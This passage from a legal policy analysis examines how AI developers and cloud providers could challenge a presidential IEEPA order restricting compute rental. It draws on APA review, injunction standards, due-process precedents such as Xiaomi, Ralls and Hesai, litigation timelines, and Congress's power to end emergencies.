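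The companies' main tool would be the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a court cancel an agency's decision if it is arbitrary, lacks enough evidence or exceeds the statute. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the President is not an "agency" under the APA, so the APA does not cover his own decisions. If Treasury chose Alder, a judge could examine Treasury's reasons. If the President named Alder in the executive order itself, the companies would have to show that he had exceeded IEEPA or violated the Constitution, not just that he had reasoned badly.

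Alder could hire American lawyers, but OFAC's rules generally require a designated company without a license to pay them from money held outside the United States. Alder could also ask OFAC to remove it from the sanctions list. That is cheaper than a lawsuit, but OFAC has no fixed deadline for deciding.

### What a judge needs to see

The quickest remedy is a temporary restraining order, which usually lasts up to 14 days and which the judge can extend once for the same period. A preliminary injunction can last until the case ends. The test is essentially the same for both, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021) sets it out. The company must show that:

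- it will probably win the case
- it will probably suffer irreparable harm without immediate help
- the balance of hardship favors it
- an injunction would serve the public interest

The last two questions become one when the government is the defendant.

Lost money is not usually irreparable harm, because the winner can collect damages later. But the federal government is immune from most damages claims, so a company may never recover what an unlawful order cost it. Judges therefore count such losses as irreparable if they are large. The provider might still struggle to prove harm, because in a chip shortage it could rent Alder's machines to somebody else within days. Alder could prove harm more easily, since it would lose weeks of work and perhaps its lead over competitors.

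Both companies would find it harder to show that the public interest favors them. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training because it gave the Navy's need to train more weight than the possible harm to whales. A judge who believed that Alder might be preparing to attack the power grid would probably reason the same way.

A successful challenge might help only the company that sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that federal judges generally may not issue injunctions that protect people outside the case. The justices left open whether a court can cancel an agency's rule for everyone under the APA. If the President banned rentals to a whole country, each provider might have to bring its own case.

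### Why judges accept the emergency

IEEPA doesn't define an "unusual and extraordinary threat", and judges have little basis for measuring one. In 1986, when importers challenged President Reagan's trade embargo on Nicaragua, a federal judge in Massachusetts declined to decide whether that country threatened the United States. Courts treat this as a political question, which the Constitution leaves to the President and Congress.

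They are more willing to decide whether a particular measure is within the President's powers. Their usual framework comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the nation's steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Jackson described three situations:

| Position of Congress | Strength of the President's claim | Likely example for compute |
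|---|---|---|
| Congress has authorized the action | Strongest | A ban on renting American chips to Alder |
| Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it | Uncertain | A new kind of order that no statute clearly covers |
| Congress has opposed it | Weakest | An order under IEEPA to stop a wholly domestic training run |

The Court applied the framework to IEEPA in *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, the Iranian assets case. Dames & Moore, an American engineering company, said Iran owed it more than $3 million for work on a nuclear power project. President Carter had canceled the court order that secured its claim. The Court found that IEEPA authorized the cancellation, which put the President in the strongest position under the framework and left the company with a heavy burden of persuasion.

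Courts can defer to the President on whether a threat exists and still decide for themselves what IEEPA authorizes, as the tariff ruling showed. Cedar, the American developer with no foreign ties, could accept the President's account of the threat and still argue that IEEPA gave him no power over its chips.

Some scholars want courts to examine the government's purpose more closely. Evans (2026), in *Trade, Tariffs, Sanctions and Security*, proposes strong deference when a measure keeps an adversary from gaining a strategic advantage, and much less when it protects domestic industry. The government is more likely to have secret information in the first case and to be using security as a pretext in the second. Under this approach, a judge would defer heavily on an order against Alder but would look more closely at a ban on foreign customers meant to keep chips cheap for American developers.

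### Xiaomi and Luokung

The best-known successful challenges to IEEPA restrictions involved the 2020 order that banned Americans from buying shares in companies the Pentagon had linked to the Chinese military. The Pentagon added the smartphone maker Xiaomi to its list of these companies on January 14, 2021, without giving a reason. The government explained why only after Xiaomi sued, in a two-page memo that relied on two facts: Xiaomi was investing heavily in 5G and AI, and a Chinese ministry had honored its chief executive as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics".

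Judge Rudolph Contreras found neither fact persuasive. Phone makers need 5G and AI to compete, and he worried that the Pentagon's reasoning would cover any Chinese company whose technology had a military use. More than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award since 2004, including the makers of infant formula and a well-known chili sauce. The Pentagon also misquoted the statute in its memo and never explained how the two facts met the statute's criteria.

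The Pentagon argued that Xiaomi was "affiliated with" the Chinese military because the two had a common purpose or a close association. The judge read "affiliated with" to require effective control, common ownership or common control. The government's lawyer conceded that he could not identify any transfer of technology from Xiaomi to the Chinese state. The judge blocked the restrictions on March 12, three days before they were due to begin and 57 days after the listing.

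The Pentagon listed Luokung, a mapping and navigation company, on the same day as Xiaomi but misspelled its name and did not correct the mistake until March 9. Its memo on Luokung had five facts, all apparently from news articles or the company's own website. Two concerned technologies with military uses, including AI. The other three were business agreements with a government mapping center, a state-owned company and Huawei.

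In *Luokung Technology Corp. et al v. U.S. Department of Defense et al* (2021), Judge Contreras found that these facts showed, at most, that Luokung might sell products to bodies with ties to the Chinese state, which he compared with Apple's dealings in China. The government's lawyer had admitted that "the game is over" if the judge kept his earlier definition of affiliation. On May 5, Judge Contreras granted an injunction, 111 days after the misspelled listing and 57 days after the correction.

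Law360's *Luokung Technology Corp. et al v. U.S. Department of Defense et al* (2021) reports that Luokung dropped the case in June, before a final judgment, after President Biden's new order let Americans buy its shares again. The order also replaced the criteria that had caused the government trouble in court.

### Does the same argument still work?

The Pentagon now keeps its list under section 1260H of a 2021 defense law, which doesn't depend on IEEPA. But companies challenge the list under the APA, so their cases show how judges now examine this kind of evidence. In December 2024 Congress added affiliation to the criteria and defined it as "close formal or informal association", which removes the narrow definition that helped Xiaomi.

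WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that does research and manufacturing for drug companies, won anyway. The Pentagon posted its listing on June 8, 2026, and a judge suspended it 60 days later, on August 7, in *Wuxi Apptec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026). The Pentagon had said that a state-owned company's investment fund held 5.32 percent of WuXi, but according to the Pentagon's sources, WuXi shares made up 5.32 percent of the fund. WuXi calculated that the fund owned about $200,000 worth of WuXi shares, or 0.001 percent of the company.

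The Pentagon also claimed that WuXi had partnered on studies with universities supervised by a Chinese defense agency, but the records listed WuXi only as an outside laboratory. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026) noted that the University of Michigan had a more direct role in one such study, so by the Pentagon's logic, Michigan would also have been a Chinese military company.

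DJI, the world's largest maker of civilian drones, has done less well. It lost in the district court in 2025, and the law firm White & Case took the result as a warning that companies need a strong factual record to overcome judges' deference on security. On August 14, 2026, the D.C. Circuit partly reversed that decision, agreeing with DJI that the unclassified record did not support the finding that it contributes to China's defense industry, according to DealStreetAsia's *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist*. But the court rejected DJI's three other arguments and returned the case to the district court. DJI was still on the Pentagon's list about 19 months after the January 2025 designation it was challenging (McNabb, 2026, *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation*).

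An order against Alder could fail for the same reasons as the Xiaomi listing if the only evidence in Treasury's file was that Alder was training a large model and that such models have military uses. Treasury would have a much better case if the file included intercepted messages about attacking the grid.

### Notice, reasons and a chance to respond

The Fifth Amendment says the government may not take away property without "due process of law". In practice, this usually means telling the owner why and letting the owner respond. In a sanctions case, the government can often do both after freezing the property, as the *Global Relief* ruling allowed.

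KindHearts, the Ohio charity that won a Fourth Amendment ruling, also won on due process. Treasury froze its assets in February 2006 without telling it the specific grounds or giving it a meaningful chance to respond, and the judge ruled in August 2009 that both failures were violations. By then the charity had been unable to use its money for three and a half years, and it later closed under a settlement.

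The Ninth Circuit reached a similar conclusion in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury* (2011). OFAC had designated the charity's Oregon branch for three reasons but told it about only one. The court held that OFAC should have given fuller notice, and should have considered giving the branch an unclassified summary of the secret evidence or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see that evidence. It also held that OFAC needed a warrant to freeze the assets. Yet the branch stayed on the list, because the court found enough evidence to support the designation and concluded that better notice would not have changed the result.

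*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) is closer to a technology company's position. Ralls, a Delaware company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area. In September 2012, President Obama ordered it to sell them under the law on foreign investment. The D.C. Circuit ruled that Ralls should have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. The law barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, but the court held that it could still review the procedure. If Alder rented chips through a Delaware subsidiary, the subsidiary could rely on *Ralls*.

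In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit extended these protections to the Pentagon's list in a case brought by Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for vehicles. According to *James Tysse Named Litigator of the Week by The American Lawyer* (2026), an announcement by Hesai's law firm, Akin, the court held for the first time that listed companies are entitled to due process before a designation becomes final. The D.C. Circuit (2026) also let the case continue even though the Pentagon had relisted Hesai in June, which makes it harder for an agency to escape a lawsuit by issuing a new decision.

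*Hesai* might not help Alder obtain a warning. The Pentagon's list does not freeze property, so a company that learns of a listing in advance has no reason to move assets out of reach. Alder, if warned, could send its model weights abroad before they were frozen.

#### Secret evidence

IEEPA lets the government show classified evidence to a judge without showing it to the company. Alder's lawyers might receive only a short unclassified summary and have to guess at the evidence they need to rebut. The judge could check the secret material for obvious gaps, but nobody from Alder would be there to explain that an intercepted message was a joke or that a suspicious engineer had left the company.

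Lyskawa (2026) reported in *DC Circ. Wary Of Drone Maker's Chinese Gov't Ties* that judges in the DJI case acknowledged that much of the government's evidence was classified. Xiaomi and Luokung had an easier case to make because the government relied only on public information about them. An emergency order over AI training would probably depend far more on classified intelligence.

#### Foreign companies

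Xiaomi and Luokung could sue under the APA although both were foreign. Constitutional claims are harder for foreign plaintiffs. The D.C. Circuit held in 1999 that a foreign organization with no property or presence in the United States has no constitutional rights. In 2001, it allowed an Iranian opposition group to claim due process because the group had an office and a bank account in Washington.

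Alder can reasonably claim to be in the second group because it has a rental contract, a prepaid balance and files on servers in Virginia. To use IEEPA, the government must argue that Alder has an interest in property under US jurisdiction, so it would be awkward to argue later that Alder has no property in the US. A court could still decide that a cloud account is too slight a connection. Birch, which rents chips in Frankfurt through a Singapore reseller, would have a much weaker claim.

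### Two months is a long time for a training run

| Case | Government action | Time from action to ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Youngstown* (1952) | Seizure of steel mills | 22 days to an injunction, 55 days to the Supreme Court's decision |
| *Xiaomi* (2021) | Ban on buying shares | 57 days to an injunction |
| *WuXi* (2026) | Pentagon listing | 60 days to an injunction |
| *Luokung* (2021) | Ban on buying shares | 111 days to an injunction |
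| *Ralls* (2014) | Forced sale of wind farms | Nearly 22 months to the appeals ruling |
| *KindHearts* (2009) | Asset freeze | About three and a half years |
| *Al Haramain* (2011) | Asset freeze | About seven and a half years to the appeals ruling |

If Alder had to wait as long as Xiaomi, it would lose almost all of a 58-day run. But Xiaomi itself took 34 days after its listing to ask for an injunction, and the judge ruled 23 days later. A developer with lawyers ready could file within a day or two. In 2020 a court blocked the TikTok app-store ban three days after Commerce published the prohibitions.

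The Supreme Court can also move quickly. Dames & Moore sued on April 28, 1981, and the Court ruled 65 days later, on July 2. It expedited the case because the United States had promised to transfer the Iranian assets by July 19.

The company usually bears the loss while its challenge is pending. By mid-February 2021, Xiaomi's market value had fallen by about $10 billion, and a European customer later withdrew from a planned partnership. WuXi's American customers paused or canceled work within days of its listing, before many of the legal restrictions had begun. Winning the injunction did not remove every risk. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIOSECURE Act Update*, it binds the Pentagon but not the White House budget office, which can separately restrict biotechnology companies.

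Suing the government for compensation rarely works. In *Chang v. United States* (1988), American engineers sought payment after President Reagan's sanctions ended their contracts with a Libyan oil company. The Federal Circuit held that the government had not taken their property, partly because anyone working in Libya at the time knew that sanctions were possible. The government would make the same argument today against a cloud provider with customers in China.

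An injunction for Alder could do just as much harm to the public. When Judge Contreras let Americans keep trading Xiaomi shares, the government could still have reimposed the ban if it had won later. But if a judge let Alder finish training and copy the weights home, a later government victory would accomplish little. A cautious judge might let the training run continue but require the weights to stay on the provider's servers until the court ruled. That would protect Alder's work without letting the company use the model abroad.

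The two sides can also agree on a temporary arrangement. Alibaba, which runs one of China's largest cloud businesses, sued over its Pentagon listing on June 23, 2026. Twelve days later, Judge Eumi Lee approved an agreement that left Alibaba on the list, but under which the Pentagon would not enforce one consequence of the listing, a rule that discourages lobbyists from representing listed companies. According to Fortune (2026), the relief lasts until she rules on Alibaba's request or 60 days after the hearing, whichever comes first. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense* shows that she held the hearing on August 27 and had not ruled by August 31.

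### Can Congress stop the order?

Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, and the National Emergencies Act (NEA) sets deadlines that prevent a committee from ignoring the resolution. The committee in the first chamber has 15 days to report it, and the chamber then has three days to vote. The same deadlines apply in the second chamber. A resolution could reach the President in 36 days if both chambers used all their time and agreed on the text.

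The President can veto a resolution to end an emergency. In 2019, Congress twice passed resolutions to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to build a border wall, and he vetoed both. Congress failed to override either veto, which would have taken two-thirds of each chamber. A President who signed an order against Alder would presumably veto such a resolution too.

Congressional leaders can also get around the timetable. In 2025 the Senate passed four resolutions to end emergencies behind the IEEPA tariffs, two of them concerning Canada. The House avoided votes that year by adopting rules that kept days from counting toward the deadline.

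A resolution also ends the whole emergency, not just the disputed order. If the order against Alder rested on the 2015 cyber emergency, ending that emergency would also remove the legal basis for sanctions on ransomware gangs. Members of Congress who opposed only the compute order would have to pass ordinary legislation, which has no special timetable and which the President could also veto.

### Have emergencies become permanent?

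Critics argue that annual renewal has become a formality. President Trump renewed the 2001 export control emergency in August 2025, as the Brennan Center records, seven years after Congress replaced the law whose lapse had prompted it. The emergency still supports a few older weapons sanctions, but Congress could put those into ordinary law too. Casey and colleagues report that Congress had never tried to end an emergency involving IEEPA before 2023, a record that supporters can read as approval and critics as neglect.

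Defenders of the system reply that sanctions need speed and continuity. If Treasury had to wait for Congress, a target could empty its accounts before they were frozen. If a freeze ended automatically whenever Congress failed to vote, a hostile government could wait for the deadline instead of negotiating. Some emergencies do end when the reason for them is gone. The South Africa emergency lasted from 1985 to 1991, and the Burma emergency from 1997 to 2016.

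The need for speed justifies letting the President act before Congress approves, but it does not justify never requiring approval. A more serious objection is that an emergency could lapse by accident, since Congress would have dozens to consider every year. Congress could reduce that risk by guaranteeing a vote on each renewal, or by requiring approval only once and then moving long-running sanctions into permanent statutes, as it has done with controls on investment in China.

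The best-known reform bill is the ARTICLE ONE Act, which Senator Mike Lee introduced in 2019. It would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it, but it exempts emergencies in which the President uses only IEEPA, because its sponsors did not want to disrupt sanctions. An ordinary compute order would therefore remain under the existing rules.

Removing the exemption would matter most for a lasting scheme, such as licenses for foreign customers who rent large clusters, because Congress would have to decide within 30 days whether the scheme should continue. The change would help a developer in the middle of a training run less, because 30 days without chips is more than half of a 58-day run. A President could also base the order on an emergency that Congress had already approved.
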